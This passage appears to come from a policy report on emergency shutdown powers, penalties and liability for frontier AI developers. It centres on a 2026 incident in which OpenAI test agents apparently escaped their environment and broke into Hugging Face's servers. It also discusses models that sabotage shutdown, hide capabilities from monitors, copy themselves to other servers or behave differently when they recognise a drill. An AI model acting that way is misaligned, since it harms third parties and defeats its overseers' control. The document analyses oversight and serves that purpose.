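| EU AI Act | The Commission finds a restriction "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission | Yes, unless an EU court suspends it | No fixed term |

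Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for triggering this power. Baker Botts reports that the risk must be foreseeable and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A fixed dollar threshold can rule out a halt that would prevent more damage than it costs. Suppose a cyberattack is certain to cause $900 million in damage without seriously hurting anybody, and a halt costing $100 million would prevent it. The judge could not order the halt, even though it would save $800 million on net.

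The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a broader trigger, but it applies later. The secretary can act after a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides a capability or action from monitoring, or does unintended things that kill at least 10 people or cause $100 million in economic damage. The secretary can also act after a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This scenario requires no minimum level of harm, so a shopping agent that looks for discounts its user didn't request might technically qualify, although any order has to be proportionate to the incident.

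But the incident must already have happened. The secretary could not issue an order based only on a test showing that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. California's proposal and ARI's blueprint would both allow action against an imminent danger, which is probably what most people mean by emergency powers.

The proposals set different standards of proof for an order. Under ARI's proposal, a court would uphold one only if there were "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that usually means enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is a fairly low standard. The AI Kill Switch Act requires only that the secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred. UA.News gives California's standard as "compelling evidence", but the state's report reportedly uses the weaker phrase "credible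 reason". The legislature would have to choose between the two, and its choice would decide many cases.

What officials must prove matters more than the standard of proof. If a judge reads "imminent severe harm" as harm that will probably happen, officials must show a probability above 50%, even though a halt in the $10 billion example is worth ordering at 1%. A statute should let officials act on a serious risk of harm and require good evidence of that risk. Anthropic's draft gets this part right, because its test is whether there is a risk of damage.

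The secretary of homeland security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A developer could therefore spend a week under a mistaken order before the secretary's deadline passed, and much longer before a court ruled.

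Anthropic's draft requires a judge to approve an order before it takes effect. This protects developers best, and judges can act within hours if necessary. But the Commerce Department would have to gather enough evidence to convince a judge with no background in AI while the model kept running. ARI's compromise looks better because it lets officials act quickly but still makes them defend their decision in court. The order binds immediately, the government has 72 hours to go to court, and the order lapses after a fixed period if the court doesn't rule.

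A short order is also much easier to justify. Suppose a three-day halt costs $10 million and gives investigators time to find out for certain whether a $10 billion danger is real. The halt is worth ordering if the probability of that danger is at least about 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold for the full halt. Real investigations will seldom be that conclusive, so the true threshold is higher, but still lower than for the full halt.

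None of these powers has to start with a shutdown, the most drastic measure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, regulators would consider a graduated scheme in which a developer first slows a model down, limits who can use it or disables one capability. UA.News reports that California officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. ARI would let officials order specific mitigations, recall a released model or halt its development. The European Commission can also request mitigations if its own evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Before doing so, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and turn any commitments the developer offers into binding ones. This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute over safeguards, but rather slow for an emergency.

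### Would any of them have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

In the breach, the monitoring alert came on 27 June, the attack took place over a weekend in mid-July, and OpenAI publicly identified its models on 21 July. For each power, we consider whether the trigger fits these events and when an official could have known enough to use it.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** was a response to the breach but might not have covered it. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models exploited the vulnerabilities during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The government's lawyers could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's production servers were not one. OpenAI's lawyers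 could point to "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined.

The bill also covers only companies that make a model available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI surely qualifies through its products, but an order might not apply to the prototype, which it offered to nobody. Congress could fix both problems by adding one sentence ending the testing exemption when a model leaves the test environment, and another covering models in internal use.

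Even on the most favourable reading, the timing of incident reports is poor. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as an incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the weekend of the attack.

Anthropic's draft covers this kind of danger, since the breach was both a cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. The obstacle is the scale of the harm, as Baker Botts observe that no incident disclosed by a leading developer has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. After 21 July, the Commerce Department could have argued that the next attack by such agents might be far worse, and a judge might have agreed. A judge probably would not have accepted that argument on 27 June, when the only evidence was an alert.

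**California's proposal** has a more suitable trigger, because agents that reach the internet without permission arguably pose a serious risk of losing human control. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its systems. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked at the alert and let the test continue. That was not quite a refusal, but it would have become one if officials had asked them to stop and they had carried on. If the state had also adopted a 48-hour reporting deadline and a definition of incidents wide enough to include the alert, officials would have known by 29 June, almost two weeks before the attack.

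**ARI's blueprint** has the best chance of early action. Its powers explicitly cover development and internal use. It would also assign a standing team of examiners to each developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that the existing rules missed, so one who saw the June alert could have reported it the same day. But it is doubtful that one alert amounts to substantial evidence of imminent severe harm, and an order issued on 27 June would have lapsed on 30 June unless officials persuaded a court to extend it.

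**The European Commission** could have done very little. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August. They also concern models on the European market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still used only for research, development and prototyping. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, from European customers would not have stopped a test on OpenAI's own computers.

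A well-drafted trigger might have let officials act two weeks early, but only with much better reporting than any American law requires. The attack was over by 21 July, when officials learned whose agents had carried it out, but an order could still have kept the prototype switched off and preserved the evidence.

### Can the developer actually shut the model down?

To carry out an order to restrict or shut down a model, a developer needs an up-to-date record of where the model runs and what its agents have started. A frontier model runs as many copies on thousands of chips, often in several data centers and sometimes on another company's cloud. Its agents may also have started programs elsewhere. In the July breach, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and that kind of code can keep running after the model that wrote it is switched off.

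No American law clearly requires developers to be able to delay, restrict or shut down a model. The California Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft of SB 53 describes a shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only", unlike SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have made developers keep the ability to shut down their models. Newsom has since changed his mind. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his September order asked for recommendations on how to require a kill switch. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the AI Kill Switch Act, also argues mainly that this requirement is missing. The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down completely.

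Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out an emergency order, and officials would check afterwards through audits, operating data or on-site inspections. This is probably the right choice, because a single government system that could disable every major model would be a very attractive target for hackers. The weakness is that a company could refuse. The bill allows penalties of up to $20 million for each day a company violates an emergency order, which is the average daily revenue of a business with $7.3 billion in annual revenue. A larger developer might lose less by paying the fine than by switching off its main product, so the power to take the company to court matters more than the fine.

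An untested shutdown procedure is not worth much. The California report goes into the most detail here, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers and their cloud providers would together prepare containment procedures for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test the procedures and check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Including the cloud providers is a good idea because they can cut the power to a model even if the developer has lost control of its own systems.

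Regular tests will still miss some failures. A company that passes a drill on a quiet afternoon could fail on a night when hundreds of agents are active and one of them has the passwords to the monitoring system. A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a drill. The most useful drills would be unannounced and would assume that some of the company's own tools no longer work.

These powers fail once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines, and an order to the developer doesn't apply to them. According to Al Bayan, the California report concedes that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider how developers make weights available when updating the bill's definitions, but it has no provision for a model that is already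 public.

The only real chance to intervene on an open-weight model is before its release. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it if trouble appears, but a mistake with public weights is permanent. Waiting another month for better tests is therefore worth more for open-weight models, and it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before releasing them. This would put open developers at a disadvantage, which is a real drawback because many researchers and small companies depend on models they can run and change themselves.

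### Mistaken orders, political orders and the people who depend on the model

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that an emergency power would work when needed. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. The July breach gives him some support, since the attack took a weekend and officials didn't know who was behind it. His objection would be much weaker if reporting were faster, or if the danger developed over weeks.

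He also expects developers to settle for "a sort of false baseline of safety", doing only what the government requires. That could well happen with detailed rules on how to build a shutdown system. The argument is weaker against the emergency power itself, because a developer can't guard against that power by filling in a form in advance and has to avoid giving officials a reason to use it.

Thierer worries more broadly that officials are "far more likely" to use the power in the wrong ways. Some mistaken orders are unavoidable, even if officials do everything right. If an authority halts models at a 1% risk of disaster, about 99 out of 100 halts close to that threshold will prevent nothing. Those 100 halts would cost $10 billion and avert one $10 billion disaster, so society would just break even. But the companies could show Congress 99 examples of needless interference, and the official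 who ordered the halts would struggle to defend them at a hearing. The authority might lose this power even after using it correctly, unless people understand beforehand that most halts near the threshold will prevent nothing.

Political misuse is the more frightening possibility. A president's appointee could use a vague finding about "unintended goals" to punish a company that had criticized the administration, or to help a competitor. The AI Kill Switch Act is quite vulnerable to this because it has a broad trigger, no stated standard of proof and no expiry date. The secretary would have to send Congress a report on each order, but the bill exempts non-public information that companies submit from public records requests, so outsiders might struggle to tell whether an order was justified.

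ARI's safeguards address most of this by putting the criteria in the statute, limiting the power to named offices and requiring prompt court review. Anthropic's draft goes further by barring every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making halts difficult, and it recently saw what officials can do without a judge when they put export controls on its own models. The worry is still legitimate. Any of the proposals could easily add a requirement to publish the reasons for each order within a few weeks, with the security details removed.

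A halt also does less good if a competitor offers an equally dangerous model the next day. If stopping one developer prevents only half the expected harm, the threshold in the $10 billion example doubles to 2%. Officials should therefore ask whether other models have the same flaw and whether they can stop those too. A state order, or even a federal one, may not reach a developer in China.

A shutdown can hurt people who did nothing wrong. By late 2026, businesses and public services had built frontier models into their daily work, and a hospital or an electricity company could lose an important system without warning. A shutdown could also disable the model a company was using to defend itself against an attack. After the breach, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said publicly that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

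The cost of halting, *C*, should include these losses, which is another reason to start with narrow measures. If the danger comes from agents that can run code, officials could disable that ability and let the hospital keep its transcription service. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and it requires companies under an order to warn their users as far as practicable. Its graduated scheme also includes moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may have the same flaw, and a backup helps only if someone has connected it in advance. Operators of critical services should have to test their fallbacks regularly, both for ordinary outages and for government orders.

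## Penalties, court orders and who answers for a breach

Emergency orders, reporting deadlines and safety frameworks work only if developers obey them. A developer with a lot of money at stake will sometimes be tempted not to, so disobeying has to cost it more than complying.

### How large does a fine have to be?

A developer that cares only about money obeys a rule when the fine *F*, multiplied by the probability *q* that a breach ends in punishment, exceeds its gain *G* from the breach:

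*q* × *F* > *G*.

Here *q* is the combined chance of detection, recognition and action, which is about 20% if each is just under 60% likely.

A hypothetical developer has $40 billion in yearly revenue, and its safety framework requires two more weeks of testing before a release. Most customers would keep paying for the current model during the delay, so suppose it costs 1% of two weeks' revenue, or about $15 million. The table shows the expected cost of three fines to this developer if the chance of punishment is 20%. The last column gives the longest delay it would accept to avoid each fine if every day of delay costs the same.

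| Fine | Expected cost of a breach | Longest delay the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | About four hours |
| $77 million | $15 million | Two weeks (break-even) |
| $1.2 billion, or 3% of revenue | $240 million | About seven months |

Better detection can't make the $1 million fine an effective deterrent. Even if punishment were certain, the developer would be about $14 million better off skipping the tests.

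The calculation leaves out several costs of a breach. Hospitals and banks may cancel contracts with a developer that broke its own safety rules, and a first violation can make the next one more expensive. But a delay can cost more than 1% of revenue. If a rival launches first and the developer loses 10% of its revenue for those two weeks, the break-even fine rises to about $770 million.

Reputation is the hardest omission to assess. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 US companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated that these companies lost 7.5 times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. However, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' total losses were roughly equal to their legal penalties. A plausible explanation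 is that investors and customers punish a company for cheating them but care less about harm to strangers. The Hugging Face breach looks more like pollution in this respect, so it would be unwise to rely on reputational damage to make up for small fines.

### The fines in current law, and the officials who impose them

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Expected cost to the hypothetical developer |
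|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | $0.2 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | $0.2 million, then $0.6 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | $0.2 million, then $0.6 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $240 million |

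Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the California figure, and the New York figures come from Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement. The bill New York's legislature had passed set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Even those would have cost the hypothetical developer an expected $2 million and $6 million, far less than the $15 million it gains.

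The state fines could still add up if a court found many violations. The developer would reach the break-even fine after 77 violations at California's maximum, or 27 at New York's. SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation, so lawyers can argue over whether ignoring a safeguard for sixty days is one violation or sixty.

A maximum fine based on revenue rises as the company grows, though regulators seldom impose the full amount. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of revenue. The largest fine under that law is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, about 1% of the company's revenue the year before. Even a 1% fine would have an expected cost of $80 million for the hypothetical developer, five times its gain. The vetoed SB 1047 would have based fines on the cost of the computing power used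 to train the model, with a maximum of 10% for a first violation and 30% after that. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have an expected cost of $20 million, just enough to deter this developer.

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines. Even if the breach had violated the law, neither Hugging Face nor a customer nor a county prosecutor could have sued OpenAI under it. But whistleblowers can bring their own cases if a developer retaliates against them.

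A single enforcement office can build expertise and apply the law consistently, whereas lawyers might bring hundreds of cases over late paperwork if anyone could sue. But the chance of punishment then depends heavily on one elected official's priorities and budget. California also has a financial interest in its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a successor might be less willing to do so.

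These penalties are very new, and only California's and the EU's applied before 2027. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes Bonta's case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. The case relies on much older laws.

### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. He makes two claims.

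One claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state also relies on the agents' unauthorized access to outside systems, including software repositories, websites and government databases.

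The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that fills a neighborhood with smoke. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that tests without proper safeguards could harm so many companies, public bodies and people online that the tests' benefits to society don't justify the risk.

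This claim is probably the riskier of the two. The agents are known to have harmed only some organizations, and a judge may hesitate to treat the danger to everybody else as a nuisance. Courts also disagree about how much nuisance law covers. California used it against manufacturers of lead paint, three of which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI is arguably in a worse position than a company selling a product, because OpenAI ran the dangerous tests itself and could have stopped them.

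#### What the state could win

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 80-odd losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be about $400,000, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every five minutes.

The total could be far larger if the judge counted each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted misleading communications, such as brochures, by the tens of thousands. Counting OpenAI's assurances about safe testing the same way might produce a large penalty, but the state would have to show who received those assurances and why they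 were misleading.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to identify, since the prototype in the breach was never on sale.

Bonta is seeking an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and this is likely to matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A rich company can pay a fine and carry on, but a company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can keep increasing the sanctions until it obeys. Contempt matters because the Unfair Competition Law's own penalty for violating an injunction is at most $6,000 per violation or per day.

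An injunction has to be specific, though. A judge can easily order OpenAI to stop a test when agents reach the internet without permission. Ordering "adequate" monitoring would bring back the problems of a vague standard, and the court would probably need an outside expert to check compliance. An injunction would also bind only OpenAI, although Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, suggests that it could send a signal to rivals.

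#### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state could still argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by breaking SB 53, because a business practice that violates almost any other statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The difference affects both the size of the penalties and what the state has to prove. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 400 times as much as the law on misleading statements. Under SB 53, the state would only have to show that OpenAI departed from its published framework, whereas in a dispute about misleading statements OpenAI can contest what a reasonable reader would have understood by "secure".

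SB 53 might play little part in the case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the breach and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks this was a mistake. OpenAI seems to see a gap too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a post in which the company asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security. If California wins without SB 53, it will show that general law can apply to a dangerous test, but other developers would still not know what SB 53 requires of them.

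#### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI denies that it obstructed the investigation. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach, according to Myrow. Pusateri also pointed to a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. His point about severity is reasonable, because "lost control" could cover anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to a break-in. But only OpenAI knows what happened in most of the 80 cases.

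Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a lawsuit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over evidence during discovery. One open question is when OpenAI found out about the breach. The company said in July that its own security team had noticed the anomalous activity, but the California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. Myrow points out that much of this evidence could stay hidden if the two sides settle before trial. Without a settlement, a final judgment could take years.

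### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida is seeking a much more drastic order. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The order would work like a release gate, but it would apply from the start of development, and a judge would impose it without any statute on frontier AI.

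A Florida court order barring OpenAI from developing new AI is unlikely to have force outside the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, because the law behind it provides for injunctions that are effective "throughout the state". A company that trains its models elsewhere might therefore lose little. Florida's fines, at up to $10,000 per violation, could be larger than California's, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

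The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has nationwide reach and has opened an industry-wide investigation. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September and said the investigation covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Myrow says the investigation followed the Hugging Face breach, but Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Myrow also notes that such investigations can take years.

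The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It usually obtains an order that sets rules for the company's future conduct, and can then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order about users' privacy in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle the FTC's claim that it had violated the order. That fine was large enough to deter almost any company, but it came seven years after the order, and AI developers release several generations of frontier models in that time.

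### Who inside the company pays?

A fine on a company takes money from its shareholders, but the executive who decided to skip the tests may still get a bonus for the launch. Whether the executive is deterred depends on what they personally gain and risk, so even a fine that is large for the company may not change the decision.

One approach is to make the board responsible, as the White House Accord does with its oversight committees. OpenAI already had a stronger arrangement. When Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. Delaware's attorney general, who also had to approve the restructuring, said the committee could halt a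 release. But the breach happened during a test, and the power to halt releases does little good during testing unless someone tells the committee what is happening in the tests.

Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee serious risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, but their insurers paid. Such lawsuits give boards a reason to ask for safety reports, but shareholders have to bring the lawsuits and must usually show bad faith, which is difficult.

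Britain goes further with its banks by naming the responsible person in advance. Since 2016, each senior bank manager has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the project's main supplier properly.

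A rule like this would have required a named OpenAI executive to answer for the decision on 27 June to let the test continue after the alert. The law should require this executive to be senior enough to stop a test and bear the commercial consequences. Otherwise the company could give the title to a safety manager with no power and blame that person when something goes wrong.

Signed certifications work in a similar way. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their financial reports. Anyone who willfully signs a false certification can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

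The evidence that these signatures help is mixed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the first round of certifications in 2002 had no noticeable effect on share prices, perhaps because investors already knew which accounts to trust. The first chief executive tried under the new rule, Richard Scrushy of the health care company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have to prove what an executive knew, and executives can deliberately limit what they are told.

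A certification for a frontier developer should therefore cover facts that someone can check, because a promise that a model is "safe" is too vague. For example, a chief executive could certify that staff investigated every serious monitoring alert in the past quarter. Before signing, the executive would have to ask whether they did, and the people who answer would want to be right. The FTC used this approach in its 2019 order, which required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that Facebook's privacy program met the order's terms.

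There is better evidence that personal financial risk makes decision-makers more careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws had shielded a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married after a certain date, so bankers who married later had less family wealth at stake. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Because the bankers differed mainly in when they had married, these differences are easier to attribute to personal liability. The setting is remote from AI, but personal liability creates the same incentive in both.

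The Florida Attorney General's Office wants a court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for harm to Floridians. Executives who run frontier developers are so rich that an ordinary fine would hardly matter to them, but losing several years of bonuses or being barred from running a frontier developer might. The company should also not be allowed to reimburse the executive for the penalty.

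Personal penalties could also drive careful people away from the jobs where they would do the most good. An engineer who takes over a badly run safety team shouldn't have to answer for her predecessor's decisions. The British test of reasonable steps largely addresses this problem, because a manager who raised the problem and asked for the resources to fix it has a good defense.

### Do heavy penalties make developers hide incidents?

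If a frank report can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, its lawyers will want fewer and vaguer reports. This objection is serious, and OpenAI's experience supports it. On 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. Two months later California sued it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents it had reported voluntarily. Florida's motion also quotes safety warnings by OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member.

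But very small penalties don't make companies candid either, since a company can have many reasons besides a fine to hide an incident. It is better to penalize companies much more for hiding a breach than for reporting it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a government can do this without weakening deterrence by charging a company that reports its own breach slightly less than the expected penalty for staying quiet.

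Suppose the full fine for the hypothetical developer is $400 million and the chance of punishment is still 20%. Staying quiet then has an expected cost of $80 million. If the fine is only $75 million for a developer that reports its breach within 48 hours, reporting costs less. That $75 million is still five times what the developer gained by skipping the tests, so it has no reason to break the rule and then confess.

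Reducing the fine for developers that report their own breaches only works if the full fine is large. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, a developer that hides a breach faces an expected fine of $0.2 million, so the fine for reporting it would have to be even lower. A low maximum therefore leaves almost no room to reward candor, although opponents of heavy fines often cite candor as a reason to keep penalties low.

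Accidental breaches need lighter penalties, because the developer has no gain for a fine to take away. In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. A frontier developer could get similar protection for a near miss that it reports promptly and then fixes. Regulators would reserve the heaviest fines for false statements, deliberate concealment and defying an order to stop.

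Each year, New York's financial regulator requires banks and insurers either to certify that they complied with its cybersecurity rules or to admit in writing where they did not and give a timetable for fixing it. The chief executive and the head of information security both sign. This is useful because an executive who knows about a problem can tell the truth without refusing to sign.

A developer might abuse leniency by reporting the same failure every few months and treating the reduced fine as a running cost, so the discount should shrink with each repetition. The promise of a lower fine also has to bind every official who could sue. If SB 53 offered a lower fine for prompt reports, California's attorney general could still use the same report as evidence under the Unfair Competition Law, unless the legislature prohibited it.

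## Liability for harm

Fines go to the government, so a business that suffers a break-in usually has to sue to recover its losses. It would sue under tort law, which lets people claim money from whoever wrongfully harmed them.

The prospect of such lawsuits can push developers to meet a safety standard even where no regulator exists. Tort law applies to AI developers without any new statute, and victims decide whether to sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on one attorney general's priorities. Damages also make a breach more expensive. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that an industry may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than to influence one agency. They still see tort law as a supplement to regulation, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

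### A negligence claim, step by step

The usual claim is negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July breach, it would have to prove four things.

The plaintiff would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. Everybody has a general duty to avoid causing foreseeable physical injury or property damage, even to strangers. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses and emotional harm, and a court might decide that the cost of investigating a break-in is a purely financial loss.

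In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that this gap will matter a lot for AI. If a badly made AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because no human committed the fraud and the developer had no duty to prevent a financial loss. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to cases in which a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, which would probably include breaking into a company's servers.

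The second element is breach. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless, for example because its staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

Hugging Face would also have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the damage, not just that OpenAI's agents did it. This means showing that the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had taken more care. That seems fairly easy here, since the agents could not have attacked anybody two weeks later if OpenAI had stopped the test.

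Finally, Hugging Face would need to prove the damage it suffered. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an AI agent in Australia allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a sold-out fitness class, and another customer lost their place. That customer has a clear grievance but hardly any loss to claim for.

A plaintiff (the person suing) who proves all four elements gets compensation. A court can add punitive damages if the defendant recklessly ignored a known danger. Two years before the breach, van der Merwe and colleagues described a fairly similar hypothetical case, in which a model being tested writes a computer worm that escapes the test environment. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

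### How much care is reasonable?

One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a precaution costs *B* and reduces the probability of a harm *L* from *p₀* to *p₁*, leaving it out is careless when

*B* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L*.

For example, a developer could spend $20 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $5 billion harm from 1% to 0.4%. This reduces the expected harm by $30 million, from $50 million to $20 million. That is more than the precaution costs, so a developer that omits it is careless. Another $20 million might cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.1%, which reduces the expected harm by only $15 million. Omitting this second precaution is not careless, even though a 0.4% chance of disaster remains.

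Juries almost never get figures this neat. The judge asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done, which is hard to answer for a frontier developer. A safety standard helps by giving them something definite to compare the developer's conduct with.

If a developer breaks a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A victim might therefore be able to use a violation of California's SB 53 in a lawsuit for damages, although only the attorney general can sue for the law's fines. A defendant such as OpenAI would reply that SB 53 is about transparency and that the legislature left its enforcement to the state. Victims would have a much better argument if a statute required developers to stop a test after a serious alert than if it required them to publish a plan.

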